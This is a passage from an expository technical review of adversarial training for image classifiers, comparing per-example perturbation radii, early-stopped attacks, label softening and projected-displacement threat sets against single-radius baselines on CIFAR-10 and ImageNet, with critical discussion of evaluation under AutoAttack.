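Ding and colleagues use margins to explain why a single large radius fails. If the fixed radius is no bigger than an image's margin, each successful training step raises a lower bound on that margin. With a bigger radius, the step raises only an upper bound, and the boundary may move closer to the image. They checked this on 500 training images from CIFAR-10, using the ℓ2 norm. After training at a fixed radius of 2.5, 37.8% of the images had margins below 0.05, compared with 20.4% after max-margin training with a limit of 3.0.

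The table shows their main CIFAR-10 results for ℓ∞ attacks, in per cent. An image counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all 320 PGD attacks, many of them transferred from other networks.

| Training | Clean | Attacked at 8/255 | Attacked at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed radius, 8/255 | 85.14 | 46.47 | 12.33 |
| Fixed radius, 16/255 | 68.86 | 46.09 | 22.73 |
| Fixed radius, 24/255 | 10.90 | 10.34 | 10.00 |
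| Max-margin, limit 12/255 | 88.59 | 43.42 | 11.45 |
| Max-margin, limit 20/255 | 86.56 | 46.89 | 16.55 |
| Max-margin, limit 32/255 | 84.36 | 47.18 | 18.91 |
| TRADES | 84.92 | 52.92 | 18.23 |

Clean accuracy is much less sensitive to the limit than to a fixed radius. Raising the limit from 12/255 to 32/255 lowers clean accuracy by four points, while raising a fixed radius from 8/255 to 16/255 lowers it by sixteen. At the usual test radius of 8/255, however, max-margin training hardly improves on training with a fixed radius, and TRADES, which also uses one radius for all images, scores more than five points higher than both.

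Gradually increasing a shared radius can also prevent the failure at 24/255. Ding and colleagues increased it from zero to 24/255 over the first 50 epochs and got 58.36% clean accuracy and 41.13% robust accuracy at 8/255.

### Stopping the attack early

Adversarial training can vary the size of the change to each image without storing any radii. In *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) keep the usual limit of ε for every image but stop PGD soon after it fools the network. They call this friendly adversarial training. A setting τ gives the number of extra steps PGD may take after the first wrong prediction. When τ is 0, the attack stops at the first wrong prediction, so an image the network already gets wrong stays unmodified.

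With steps of 0.02 on the two-pixel example, early-stopped PGD would end after four steps at (0.52, 1.00), exactly on the boundary. Ordinary PGD would continue to (0.50, 1.00), where the model predicts the wrong class. Early stopping therefore reduces the effective radius from 0.10 to 0.08. If PGD can't make the model misclassify an image, that image gets the full attack.

They stop the attack early because a full attack can move an image deep into the region of another class. If this happens to many images, the attacked versions of two classes mix together, making both classes hard for the network to learn. They plotted the outputs of an inner layer for two CIFAR-10 classes and found heavy mixing after 20 PGD steps, but little after early-stopped PGD. This mixing is in the network's representation, so it doesn't mean that people would confuse the images.

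The method also takes little compute, because most attacks early in training stop after a few steps. As the network becomes more robust, PGD needs more steps to cause a misclassification, so the attacks get harder without a preset schedule.

The following CIFAR-10 results are in per cent. The first three rows are for WideResNet-32-10 and the rest for the slightly deeper WideResNet-34-10.

| Training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps at 8/255 |
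|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training, 8/255 | 87.30 | 45.80 |
| Friendly, up to 8/255 | 89.34 | 46.13 |
| Friendly, up to 16/255 | 87.00 | 49.86 |
| TRADES (β = 6), 8/255 | 84.92 | 56.61 |
| Friendly TRADES, up to 8/255 | 86.60 | 55.98 |
| Friendly TRADES, up to 16/255 | 84.39 | 57.12 |

At the same limit, stopping early adds about two points of clean accuracy and leaves robust accuracy nearly unchanged. With the limit doubled, the method instead improves robustness and keeps clean accuracy roughly the same. The figures for the ordinary methods come from earlier papers, so other training details may explain part of the difference.

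Zhang and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that robustness needn't compromise accuracy on unmodified images. Their best clean accuracy in the table is about six points below the 95.50% that Balaji and colleagues report for an ordinarily trained WideResNet-32-10. Zhang and colleagues' own tests of τ also show a trade-off. Clean accuracy keeps falling as τ rises, while robust accuracy climbs at first and then levels off at around two extra steps.

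### Softening the label as the radius grows

All these methods train the network to give the original label with full confidence, however far the attack has moved the image. Customized adversarial training, or *CAT* (Cheng, Lei and colleagues, 2020), changes the label as well as the radius. Each image starts with a radius of zero. Every time the algorithm visits an image, it attacks at the stored radius plus 0.005, or about 1.3/255. If the attack fails, the stored radius grows by 0.005, up to a limit of 8/255; otherwise it stays the same.

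If every attack on an image fails, its radius reaches the limit on the seventh visit. The rule never reduces a radius. CAT needs only one attack per visit because it trains on the same attacked image it used for the test. When an attack succeeds, CAT may therefore train on an image slightly outside the stored radius.

The new label is

ỹᵢ = (1 − c·εᵢ) · yᵢ + c·εᵢ · u

where yᵢ puts all the probability on the original class and u is a random set of class probabilities that add up to 1. With the setting c = 10, an image at the full 8/255 keeps 69% of the probability on its original class and spreads the other 31% at random. With ten classes, the original class ends up with 72% on average. At a radius of 0.005, it gets more than 95%.

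Cheng and colleagues' rule softens labels more for images farther from the class boundary, so an image far inside its class gets the softest label. An image very close to the boundary has a small radius and keeps an almost certain label, even though a slight change would take it to the boundary. This doesn't match their justification for softening labels, which is that a perfect two-class model should output 50% for each class at the boundary.

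With a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, CAT's reported accuracy is remarkably high, at 93.48% on clean images and 73.38% under 20-step PGD at 8/255. It falls to 61.88% under C&W, an attack that directly compares the correct class's score with the highest score among the wrong classes. Adding a similar comparison to the training loss raised accuracy under C&W to 71.67% but lowered clean accuracy to 89.61%.

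There are good reasons to doubt these numbers. An 11-point gap between two attacks on one network suggests that softened labels make PGD's usual loss a poor guide, and Cheng and colleagues note that label smoothing tends to help more against PGD than against C&W. The best network on RobustBench's leaderboard, from 2024, has 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, so a result of 73% from 2020 needs a much stronger test than PGD. The researchers also ran PGD for up to 500 steps on a smaller network, and accuracy fell by only about two points, but more steps don't help much if the attack is following the wrong loss.

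The ablation study on the smaller network is more informative about radii. Combining individual radii with softened labels raised robust accuracy much above that of ordinary adversarial training, but neither did so alone.

### Setting the radius from confidence

Searching for a radius takes extra attacks or extra bookkeeping. A cheaper approach is to calculate one from the network's output on the unmodified image. Fakorede, Atsague and Tian (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget*, use the formula

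εᵢ = exp(α · mᵢ) · 8/255

Here mᵢ is the probability that the network gives to the right class minus the highest probability that it gives to a wrong one. For ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10, α is 0.58. An image with 98% on the right class and 1% on the runner-up then gets a radius of 14.0/255. The radius is 8.5/255 if those probabilities are 50% and 40%, and 5.3/255 if the network gives the right class 10% and a wrong one 80%.

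Fakorede and colleagues wanted to strengthen attacks on easy images, whereas Balaji and colleagues mainly wanted to protect clean accuracy. Fakorede and colleagues argue that a fixed radius makes attacks on easy images too weak for the network to learn much from. Using a first-order approximation, they show that an attack of a given size raises the loss less on images whose loss is already low. Enlarging the radius for those images compensates for this.

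Training uses a radius of 4/255 for every image for the first 80 of 110 epochs, and only then switches to the formula. Results for different values of α on WideResNet-34-10 show roughly how much this schedule contributes. The second column gives the range the formula allows.

| Training | Possible radii, in 1/255 | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 8 | 86.21% | 51.92% |
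| Formula, α = 0.1 | 7.2–8.8 | 88.93% | 51.67% |
| Formula, α = 0.58 | 4.5–14.3 | 86.82% | 54.16% |
| Formula, α = 1.2 | 2.4–26.6 | 83.75% | 53.50% |
| Formula, α = 0.58, no warm-up | 4.5–14.3 | 84.39% | 53.87% |

When α is 0.1, the radii are almost equal, and clean accuracy is 2.7 points higher than with ordinary adversarial training, with nearly the same robust accuracy. The gentle first 80 epochs probably explain most of that gain. Raising α to 0.58 increases accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.5 points but lowers clean accuracy by 2.1 points. The formula enlarges the radius of every image that the network classifies correctly, so raising α also raises the average radius. Using one larger radius for every image in the last 30 epochs might have a similar effect.

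The main result uses an α of 0.58 and has the same figures as this tuning table, so the researchers apparently chose α using the same test they report. The improvement is still notable because it holds under AutoAttack and also appears on two other datasets and with TRADES.

A second version of the formula replaces mᵢ with the spread of the network's probabilities around the probability of the right class. It never gives a radius below 8/255, and, oddly, it can give a larger radius to an image that the network misclassifies more badly. With α at 0.62 and ten classes, an image that the network gets wrong with complete confidence receives 9.7/255, while an image on which the network gives every class the same probability receives 8/255.

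Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, apply the same idea to training with one attack step per image. This training can lead to catastrophic overfitting, where the network suddenly loses robustness to stronger attacks but still resists the one-step attack. To find the cause, they sorted each batch of 128 images into groups by the network's confidence and changed the radius for one group at a time.

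Doubling the radius to 16/255 for the quarter of images with the highest confidence did no harm, but doubling it for the quarter with the lowest confidence tended to cause catastrophic overfitting. Reducing the radius from 8/255 to 4/255 for only the four lowest-confidence images in each batch of 128 raised clean accuracy by 1.06 points and accuracy under ten-step PGD by 0.47 points.

Their method, distribution-aware dynamic guidance, sets the radius from the image's confidence rank r in the batch:

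εᵢ = 8/255 + (2/255) · [tanh(r − 8) − tanh(120 − r)]

The function tanh changes quickly from −1 to 1 around zero, so the formula mostly produces three values. Roughly eight images get about 4/255, eight get about 12/255, and the rest keep 8/255. Zhao and colleagues intend the largest radii for the most confident images. The formula does this only if rank 1 is the least confident image, but their text ranks the images in the opposite order.

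The method also changes the labels of misclassified images and adds a term that smooths the network's output. It raises accuracy under ten-step PGD on CIFAR-10 from 56.36% with TDAT, the earlier fast method used in these experiments, to 60.44%. Most of this apparent gain disappears under AutoAttack, a stronger attack, where accuracy rises only from 48.06% to 48.08%. Removing only the individual radii lowers clean accuracy by 1.0 point, PGD accuracy by 0.9 and C&W accuracy by 0.3, so their contribution is small but fairly consistent.

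### Which images get the larger radii

| Method | Larger radius | Smaller radius |
|---|---|---|
| IAAT | Attacks near the stored radius keep failing | Attacks keep succeeding |
| Max-margin training | Image is far from the model's boundary | Image is close to it |
| Friendly training | PGD needs many steps or never succeeds | PGD succeeds quickly |
| CAT | Many attacks have failed so far | An early, small attack succeeds |
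| 2024 formula from probabilities | Network is confidently right | Network is confidently wrong |
| 2026 confidence ranking | Among the most confident in the batch | Among the least confident |

These rules all favour images that are easy for the current network, with one exception in max-margin training. Once an image's margin reaches d_max, the method still attacks the image to measure the margin, but it trains the network only on the original. Training therefore focuses on widening margins that are still below d_max.

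Methods that reweight images in the loss usually take the opposite approach to the radius rules, keeping one radius and giving more weight to images near the boundary. Fakorede and colleagues tested two of these methods, GAIRAT and MAIL, on WideResNet-34-10. Both had over 60% accuracy under 20-step PGD, but under AutoAttack GAIRAT had only 42.29% and MAIL 47.11%, both lower than ordinary adversarial training. Giving hard images more weight can therefore reduce robustness, though it isn't clear whether giving them larger radii would fail for the same reason.

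Rules based on the data can also conflict with rules based on the network. An image may be far from any image of another class but close to the network's decision boundary. The nearest-other-class rule would then give it a large radius, while every method in the table would give it a small one.

### When a wrong boundary justifies itself

In Cheng and colleagues' equations, each radius depends on the network's weights, which in turn depend on the radii. This is a difficulty because if the decision boundary is in the wrong place, the radii will be wrong too, and training on them may keep the boundary there.

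In the earlier grey-square task, the true boundary is at a brightness of 0.50. Suppose the network's boundary is at 0.45, and the training data contain a dark square at 0.44 and a light one at 0.60.

| Square | Distance to true boundary | Distance to network's boundary | Perturbation set with the network's distance as radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark, 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.43 to 0.45 |
| Light, 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.45 to 0.75 |

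Both sets end at the wrong boundary, so training on them does nothing to correct it. The light square's set even trains the network to label squares between 0.45 and 0.50 as light, when they are dark. A fixed radius of 0.05 would work better here, because the dark square's set would reach 0.49 and the network would have to move its boundary at least that far.

The methods get stuck in different ways. IAAT would leave both radii about where they are. CAT would also have a later problem, because the light square would keep its radius of 0.15 even if the boundary moved to 0.50. Max-margin training can avoid getting stuck if its limit, d_max, is low enough. With d_max at 0.10, the light square already has a sufficient margin, so only the dark square would push the boundary, until the boundary reached 0.50. With d_max at 0.20, both squares would push it from opposite sides.

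Experiments with IAAT suggest that this dependence matters for real networks. Balaji and colleagues trained WideResNets with and without the warm-up at a single radius:

| Dataset | Warm-up | Clean | PGD-1000 at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Yes | 90.67% | 46.54% |
| CIFAR-10 | No | 92.62% | 41.11% |
| CIFAR-100 | Yes | 68.80% | 24.36% |
| CIFAR-100 | No | 75.48% | 13.71% |

Each pair used the same images and the same rule for changing the radii, but on CIFAR-100, leaving out the ten-epoch warm-up lowered robust accuracy by more than 10 points. The outcome therefore depends heavily on where the process starts, which it shouldn't if the rule simply found how much room each image has. The results don't prove that wrong boundaries reinforced themselves, since what a network learns early on can also affect the final network in other ways.

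A related problem is that when PGD fails, these methods enlarge the image's radius or keep it large, even if a stronger attack would have succeeded. When Ding and colleagues trained only on points at the boundary, the loss became so flat around the images that PGD often couldn't find the shortest successful change. They made the loss steeper by giving one third of the weight to unmodified images.

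Fakorede and colleagues tested a WideResNet-34-10 trained with max-margin training and found 57.12% accuracy under 20-step PGD but 44.52% under AutoAttack. If PGD overestimates robustness that much at test time, it probably still overestimated many margins during training.

Some evidence connects the radii to the images themselves. Balaji and colleagues show examples with small IAAT radii that look ambiguous, and changes of 16/255 make them look like another class. Images with large radii look unambiguous, and changes of the same size don't make them look like another class. But these are selected examples, judged by the researchers themselves, and an ambiguous image is also likely to be hard for a network for other reasons.

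A more direct check would be to train several networks separately and compare the radii they produce for the same image. A radius that reflects the true label should stay about the same when the architecture, starting weights or warm-up length changes. People could then label attacked images just inside and just outside that radius.

Until someone has such evidence for a given dataset, it's safer to limit how much the radii can vary. The 2026 ranking rule keeps them between 4/255 and 12/255, and IAAT's ImageNet version never goes below 4/255. A lower limit ensures that the network is still trained to be robust on hard images. An upper limit reduces the number of wrongly labeled examples added to the training data when the network is confidently wrong. These limits don't correct the decision boundary, and choosing them is still somewhat arbitrary, as it is when one radius is used for every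 example.

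## Do per-example radii beat a well-tuned single radius?

Choosing a radius for every training image requires extra attacks or settings, and it can reinforce a wrong decision boundary. It is worthwhile only if the resulting network is better than one trained with a single radius tuned with equal care. Published comparisons don't yet show this. Max-margin training, or MMA, is less robust than ordinary adversarial training under strong attacks. A newer rule gains about two points under the same attacks, but a larger shared radius might produce a similar gain.

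### What a fair comparison needs

A comparison is fair if it meets these conditions:

- The tester chooses the test perturbations without using either network.
- The single-radius baseline is a curve. The tester trains networks at several shared radii, or with several values of the TRADES weight β, and plots clean accuracy against robust accuracy.
- All networks have the same architecture, training data and training schedule.
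- The attack is AutoAttack or one adapted to the defence.
- The results cover several test radii, because a method can gain at small radii and lose at large ones, as IAAT did on ImageNet.

The first condition matters because a network can look robust when tested on perturbation sets that its own training rule has shrunk. The table gives invented numbers for two networks and four test images. Network A trained with a rule that reduces each radius until attacks fail, and network B trained with one shared radius. Both networks classify all four images correctly before any attack. Distances are in steps of 1/255.

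| Image | A's margin | A's own radius | A robust within its own radius? | A robust at 8? | B's margin | B robust at 8? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | Yes | No | 6 | No |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | Yes | No | 9 | Yes |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | Yes | No | 9 | Yes |
| 4 | 26 | 25 | Yes | Yes | 10 | Yes |

Network A has 100% robust accuracy on its own perturbation sets. When every image is tested at radius 8/255, A has 25% robust accuracy and network B has 75%. Reporting A's average radius wouldn't reveal this drop, because that average is also 8/255. If a rule could shrink every radius to zero, robust accuracy on its sets would equal clean accuracy.

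Balaji et al. and Ding et al. avoid this mistake by attacking every test image at the same radius. Using a different perturbation set for each test image can also be fair if the sets come from a source outside the networks, such as human labels.

Evaluating with weak attacks can rank two training methods in the wrong order. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) trained one network on attacks that raised the standard cross-entropy loss and another on attacks that raised a margin loss, which compares the right class's score with the best wrong one. Under 40-step PGD, the margin network looked better, with 54.72% accuracy against 53.87%. A stronger mixture of attacks, including two from AutoAttack, reversed the order, with 48.79% for the margin network and 50.80% for the cross-entropy network.

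Croce and colleagues also restrict which defences RobustBench accepts. The network's gradients must generally be nonzero, its output must be deterministic, and it must not run an optimisation while classifying. Defences that break these rules often make gradient-based attacks harder without making the network more robust. Per-example radii don't break them, because they are used only during training.

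### A slightly larger radius for every image

Many per-example rules raise the average radius as well as varying the radius across examples. IAAT's average settled at about 11/255, and the margin formula of Fakorede and colleagues gives every correctly classified image a radius above 8/255. A larger average alone could increase robust accuracy at 8/255, so the baseline should include single radii above 8/255.

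Gowal and colleagues ran this control on CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-28-10. They trained networks at 1, 1.1 and 1.2 times a radius of 8/255, then attacked each one at 8/255 with their strong mixture of attacks. They repeated the experiment with 500,000 extra images that a classifier had labelled. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training | Clean | Attacked | Clean, extra photographs | Attacked, extra photographs |
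|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 8/255 | 84.85 | 50.80 | 90.93 | 58.41 |
| Ordinary, 8.8/255 | 82.13 | 51.65 | 90.16 | 58.72 |
| Ordinary, 9.6/255 | 83.60 | 51.81 | 89.39 | 58.77 |
| TRADES, 8/255 | 82.74 | 51.91 | 88.36 | 59.45 |

Robust accuracy at 8/255 varied by about 0.23 points over ten training runs, so the gain of 1.01 points at 9.6/255 is probably real. It brings ordinary training almost level with TRADES. With the extra photographs the gain is only 0.36 points, little more than the variation between runs. Gowal and colleagues add, without figures, that TRADES didn't benefit in the same way from a larger radius.

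A per-example method should therefore beat ordinary training at 8/255 by more than about a point before we credit its individual radii. Even the control at 9.6/255 is incomplete, because IAAT's average radius is larger. Much larger shared radii probably don't help, though, since training at 16/255 greatly reduced clean accuracy in Ding and colleagues' experiments without improving robustness at 8/255.

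A sharper control would shuffle a method's radii among the images in each epoch. The average and spread of the radii would stay the same, so any advantage of the original method over the control would have to come from matching radii to images.

Fakorede and colleagues report no run with a larger single radius. Without the gentle warm-up, their formula for per-example radii gained 1.95 points of accuracy under AutoAttack over ordinary training and lost 1.82 points of clean accuracy. Gowal and colleagues raised the single radius to 9.6/255, which gained 1.01 points of robust accuracy and lost 1.25 points of clean accuracy. Both changes gain roughly one point of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy lost, so the formula may have little advantage over a larger single radius.

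The results with TRADES are harder to explain this way. When α is 0.1, all radii stay close to 8/255, and the network has 86.82% clean accuracy and 53.76% accuracy under AutoAttack. Raising α to 0.42 widens the range of radii to between 5.3/255 and 12.2/255, lowers clean accuracy to 86.09%, and raises AutoAttack accuracy to 54.38%. If TRADES gains nothing from a larger shared radius, the extra 0.6 points under AutoAttack may come from the individual radii. The gain is small, though, and this inference combines experiments with different networks and training schedules.

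Fakorede and colleagues also tested ordinary training with and without the formula at 6/255, 10/255 and 12/255. The formula added between 2.5 and 3.5 points at each radius. A fair comparison needs results like these, but they used only 20-step PGD, and the ordinary baseline apparently had no warm-up.

### MMA and GAIRAT under stronger attacks

The low AutoAttack results for MMA and GAIRAT come from WideResNet-34-10 networks that Fakorede and colleagues retrained. The table compares them with ordinary training and adds results for two more attacks. All results are percentages on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. SPSA estimates gradients by querying the network many times.

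| Training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | C&W | SPSA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 86.21 | 56.12 | 54.95 | 61.05 | 51.92 |
| MMA | 86.29 | 57.12 | 57.59 | 59.87 | 44.52 |
| GAIRAT | 85.41 | 60.76 | 45.02 | 52.32 | 42.29 |

MMA is one point better than standard adversarial training under PGD but more than seven points worse under AutoAttack. Fakorede and colleagues conclude that MMA does not improve on standard adversarial training against strong attacks. However, they were promoting a rival method and trained MMA with their own learning rate and batch size, which may have disadvantaged it.

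RobustBench lists an MMA network with 84.36% clean accuracy, the same figure that Ding and colleagues gave for their network with a limit of 32/255, so this is probably that network. Ding and colleagues measured 47.18% robust accuracy with 320 PGD attacks. AutoAttack lowers this to 41.44% with only four kinds of attack, so using different kinds evidently finds failures that repeating one kind many times misses.

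GAIRAT, introduced in *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020), keeps one radius but gives more weight in the loss to images that the model misclassifies after only a few PGD steps. This is meant to stop the many images that already resist attack from dominating training. All images have equal weight for the first 30 epochs.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) retrained GAIRAT on the CIFAR-10 training images alone. Multiplying the network's output scores by ten before computing the loss lowered GAIRAT's accuracy under PGD from about 54% to 43.89%, but made the attack weaker against networks from ordinary and friendly training.

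Hitaj and colleagues report that a longer attack also failed to reveal the problem, since even 200 PGD steps with a very small step size hardly reduced GAIRAT's accuracy. The lowest accuracy they list for each method is 46.08% for ordinary training, 45.80% for friendly training and 43.27% for GAIRAT.

They attribute the gap to gradient masking, where an attack can no longer use the gradients to find the network's real weaknesses. They say the unequal weights bias the network towards some images, and that scaling the scores makes the gradients useful again.

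Scaling up the scores could help an attack by concentrating it on the closest wrong class, which it is most likely to reach. Suppose the right class scores 1.2, the closest wrong class 1.0 and eight other classes 0.5 each. The cross-entropy gradient pushes the image towards every wrong class in proportion to its probability, so only 17% of the push is towards the closest one. Multiplying the scores by ten raises that share to 95%. C&W also concentrates on the strongest wrong class, and it reduces GAIRAT's accuracy to 45.02%. It doesn't reveal MMA's weakness, however, so that weakness must have a different cause.

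GAIRAT does much better with extra training photographs, but the high score is very little evidence for GAIRAT itself. RobustBench lists a GAIRAT WideResNet-28-10 with 59.64% accuracy under AutoAttack. Another WideResNet-28-10, trained with extra data but without the reweighting, has 59.53%.

Friendly training also remains robust under AutoAttack, with 53.51% robust accuracy on WideResNet-34-10. TRADES reaches 53.08% on the same architecture, with clean accuracy 0.4 points higher. Stopping attacks early therefore seems to do no harm, but it improves very little on a single-radius method.

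### What drives the leading scores

On 2 April 2026, the top network on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard was the WideResNet-94-16 of Bartoldson and colleagues, with 73.71% robust accuracy at 8/255, well below the rough ceiling of 90% for a classifier that agrees with people. Second was MeanSparse, the same network with an added operation that removes small variations in its features. Its robust accuracy is 75.28% under AutoAttack, so Bunzel names it the most robust model, but an attack adapted to the added operation lowers the figure to 73.10%, which puts it behind the original.

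RobustBench's notes on the top ten entries in its leaderboard mention synthetic images, modified architectures and combinations of several networks, but not per-example radii. Some of these entries could still use per-example radii, because RobustBench doesn't list training radii. Among methods that do adapt the perturbation to each image, friendly training ranks 64th and MMA ranks 84th.

Extra data and larger networks have a much clearer effect. The next table gives RobustBench's CIFAR-10 results for large WideResNets, in per cent.

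| Network | Extra training images | Clean | Best known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16, 2020 | None | 85.29 | 57.14 |
| WideResNet-70-16, 2020 | 500,000 photographs | 91.10 | 65.87 |
| WideResNet-70-16, 2021 | 100 million synthetic | 88.74 | 66.10 |
| WideResNet-70-16, 2023 | 50 million synthetic | 93.25 | 70.69 |
| WideResNet-94-16, 2024 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68 | 73.71 |

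The first two rows are from Gowal and colleagues. The extra photographs account for most of the nearly nine-point difference between them, though the training schedule changed too. Their smaller WideResNet-28-10 reached 62.76% with the photographs, about three points less than the larger network. The 2023 network used half as many synthetic images as the 2021 one but did better, probably because it used a better image generator.

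These effects are several times larger than the disputed one- or two-point difference between per-example and shared radii. If an experiment combined per-example radii with more data or a bigger network, it would be easy to attribute the improvement to the wrong change.

On ImageNet, where the test radius is 4/255, the best model in RobustBench's tables of 22 May 2026 has 59.68% robust accuracy and 78.62% clean accuracy. It is a Swin-L, a large transformer network, trained with MIMIR, which is based on filling in hidden parts of images. Another team's Swin-L has 59.56% robust accuracy, a difference of six images in a 5,000-image evaluation like Croce and colleagues' ImageNet example. Replacing Swin-L with the smaller Swin-B lowers robust accuracy by more than three points for each method.

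The rankings provide little evidence about recent work. Bunzel's 98 robust models in the main CIFAR-10 category all date from 2018 to 2024, and the list doesn't include IAAT, CAT or the 2024 formula.

CIFAR-10 may also be a poor place to look for higher clean accuracy, the main promised benefit of per-example radii. The most robust WideResNet-28-10 on RobustBench has 92.16% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, and Bunzel gives 96.0% for the same architecture with ordinary training. On CIFAR-100 the corresponding figures are 73.85% and 80.75%. That leaves 6.9 points to recover, compared with 3.8 on CIFAR-10, so a real advantage from per-example radii should be easier to detect.

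## Can the set have a different shape around each example?

A per-example radius makes the perturbation set larger around some images than others, but the set is still a ball, so the image can change by the same amount in every direction. For the rose hip photograph, the harmless noise was as large as the change that altered the class, so no radius could include the first and exclude the second.

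The limit on a change can depend on the direction of the change, on the input, or on both:

| Perturbation set | Limit depends on direction | Limit depends on input |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 ball, one common radius | No | No |
| ℓ2 ball, per-example radius | No | Yes |
| Ball in a weighted norm | Yes | No |
| Projected displacement, Voronoi cell | Yes | Yes |

An LPIPS ball also varies in both ways, but its shape comes from a neural network, whereas projected displacement and Voronoi cells take their shape directly from the training examples.

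### Limits measured towards other classes

If x̃ is an image of a different class from x, then somewhere on the straight line from x to x̃ the true label has to change. Muthukumar and colleagues call the direction of this line unsafe. Their projected displacement threat, or PD threat, measures how far a change δ moves x in the unsafe directions:

d(x, δ) = max over x̃ of max(⟨δ, u⟩, 0) / (β · ‖x̃ − x‖₂), with u = (x̃ − x) / ‖x̃ − x‖₂

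The product ⟨δ, u⟩ is the length of δ's projection on the unsafe direction u. With the paper's value of β = 1/2, a change δ has a threat of 1 when it moves x halfway towards some image of another class.

Suppose x is at (0, 0), and the examples of other classes are at (4, 0) and (0, 2). Half their distances from x are 2 and 1.

| Change δ | Towards (4, 0), divided by 2 | Towards (0, 2), divided by 1 | Threat |
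|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 0) | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| (0, 1.5) | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| (2, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (−100, −100) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The changes (1.5, 0) and (0, 1.5) have the same length, but the second has twice the threat of the first. A change has a threat of at most 1 if δ₁ ≤ 2 and δ₂ ≤ 1. This set is convex, with a corner at (2, 1), and extends without limit as δ₁ or δ₂ decreases. The valid pixel range limits changes to an image, but the image can become unrecognisable long before it reaches that limit. Muthukumar and colleagues therefore attack networks using only changes that also lie in an ℓ∞ ball.

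Attacks can bring a change back to the set with fairly little computation. Doubling a change doubles its threat, so dividing a change by its threat puts it on the edge of the set. For example, (3, 0.5) has a threat of 1.5, and dividing by 1.5 gives (2, 0.33). A slower method repeatedly adjusts the change to meet whichever limit it breaks most. Here, that gives (2, 0.5), the nearest allowed point.

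### A guarantee that needs the true labels

Muthukumar and colleagues also define an exact version of the threat. It considers every direction in which the true label changes at some distance, and it divides by the distance at which the label first changes. Theorem 1 of their paper has two parts:

- A classifier that always gives the true label keeps its answer under every change with an exact threat of at most 1.
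- A classifier that doesn't keep its answer under all such changes, at every input, gets some input wrong.

A change that alters the true label has an unsafe direction and goes past the point where the label first changes, so its threat is more than 1. The set of changes with a threat of at most 1 therefore contains none that alter the true label, and a classifier that switches its answer inside the set must be making a mistake. The stability and correctness definitions agree on this set, so robustness over it can't conflict with accuracy.

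But anyone who could calculate the exact threat would already know the true label of every input. The version that uses training images has no such guarantee. In the grey-square task, the true boundary is at a brightness of 0.50. Suppose the training data contain a dark square at 0.48 and the closest light one is at 0.60. The dark square's set extends up to 0.54, so it includes light squares between 0.50 and 0.54 and gives them the label "dark".

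The choice of training images adds another error. On ImageNet, Muthukumar and colleagues keep only 50 images per class to save memory and time. For each class, they start with a random image and repeatedly add the one least similar to those already chosen. With 1,000 classes, every image has 49,950 unsafe directions, but the closest image from another class may not be among those kept.

Leaving close images out of the selection can make the sets of different classes overlap. Suppose class A has one example at 0 on a line, class B has examples at 3 and 4, and the selection keeps only 0 and 4. The set around 0 extends up to 2, while the set around 3 starts at 1.5, so training would require both labels for points between 1.5 and 2. Muthukumar and colleagues recommend keeping enough images that the difference between any two training images of different classes has a threat above 1. On ImageNet,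 20 images per class were enough to meet this condition. The three points on the line also meet it, so it doesn't prevent overlaps.

### Noise, blur and snow on ImageNet

To test the threat on real images, Muthukumar and colleagues applied 30 standard kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur, JPEG compression and snow, to 5,000 ImageNet validation images at five strengths each, and treated all of these changes as safe. For unsafe changes, they used the difference between two validation images of different classes, which turns one image into the other when added to it.

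Many corruptions were as large in ℓ∞ distance as replacing the whole picture, so any ℓ∞ limit that excluded replacements also excluded those corruptions. A limit on either PD threat or DreamSim could exclude replacements and still keep most corruptions. PD threat did this without a pretrained vision model or human similarity ratings, which is useful for tasks where even experts find similarity hard to judge.

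The table gives results for one photograph of a lionfish, with each corruption at its strongest setting. The last row shows the limits that Muthukumar and colleagues used to separate low threat from high threat.

| Change | ℓ∞ | PD threat | DreamSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe change | 0.90 | 3.30 | 0.64 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Motion blur | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| JPEG compression | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
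| Brightness | 0.47 | 1.41 | 0.20 |
| Snow | 0.82 | 2.53 | 0.53 |
| Limit | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |

Noise has a low PD threat because it raises some pixels and lowers others at random, so its projection onto the direction towards any particular picture mostly cancels out. Brightening moves all the pixels the same way, which probably takes the lionfish a good distance towards the many brighter pictures in the training data. PD is the only one of the three measures whose limit the brightened lionfish exceeds.

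The unsafe changes in these tests are easy to recognize, because replacing a whole picture moves it all the way to another class and PD sets its limit halfway. The label-changing perturbations that cause trouble in adversarial training are much smaller, like those that raters found in CIFAR-10 images attacked at 8/255.

### Adding masks and class hierarchies

PD threat treats all pixels alike, although changing the background rarely changes what a picture shows. A segmented version, PD-S, calculates the projection only over the pixels of the main object. Muthukumar and colleagues find the object automatically by prompting SAM, a model that outlines objects, with the centre of the picture. In one example, corrupting the background gave a PD threat of 1.4 and a PD-S threat of 0, while corrupting the foreground gave a PD threat of 0.68 and a PD-S threat of 1.78.

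The mask can also exclude harmless changes from the set. With the mask, the value for motion blur on the lionfish image rises from 0.43 to 1.29, over the limit of 1, because the blur's effect on the background no longer partly offsets its effect on the fish.

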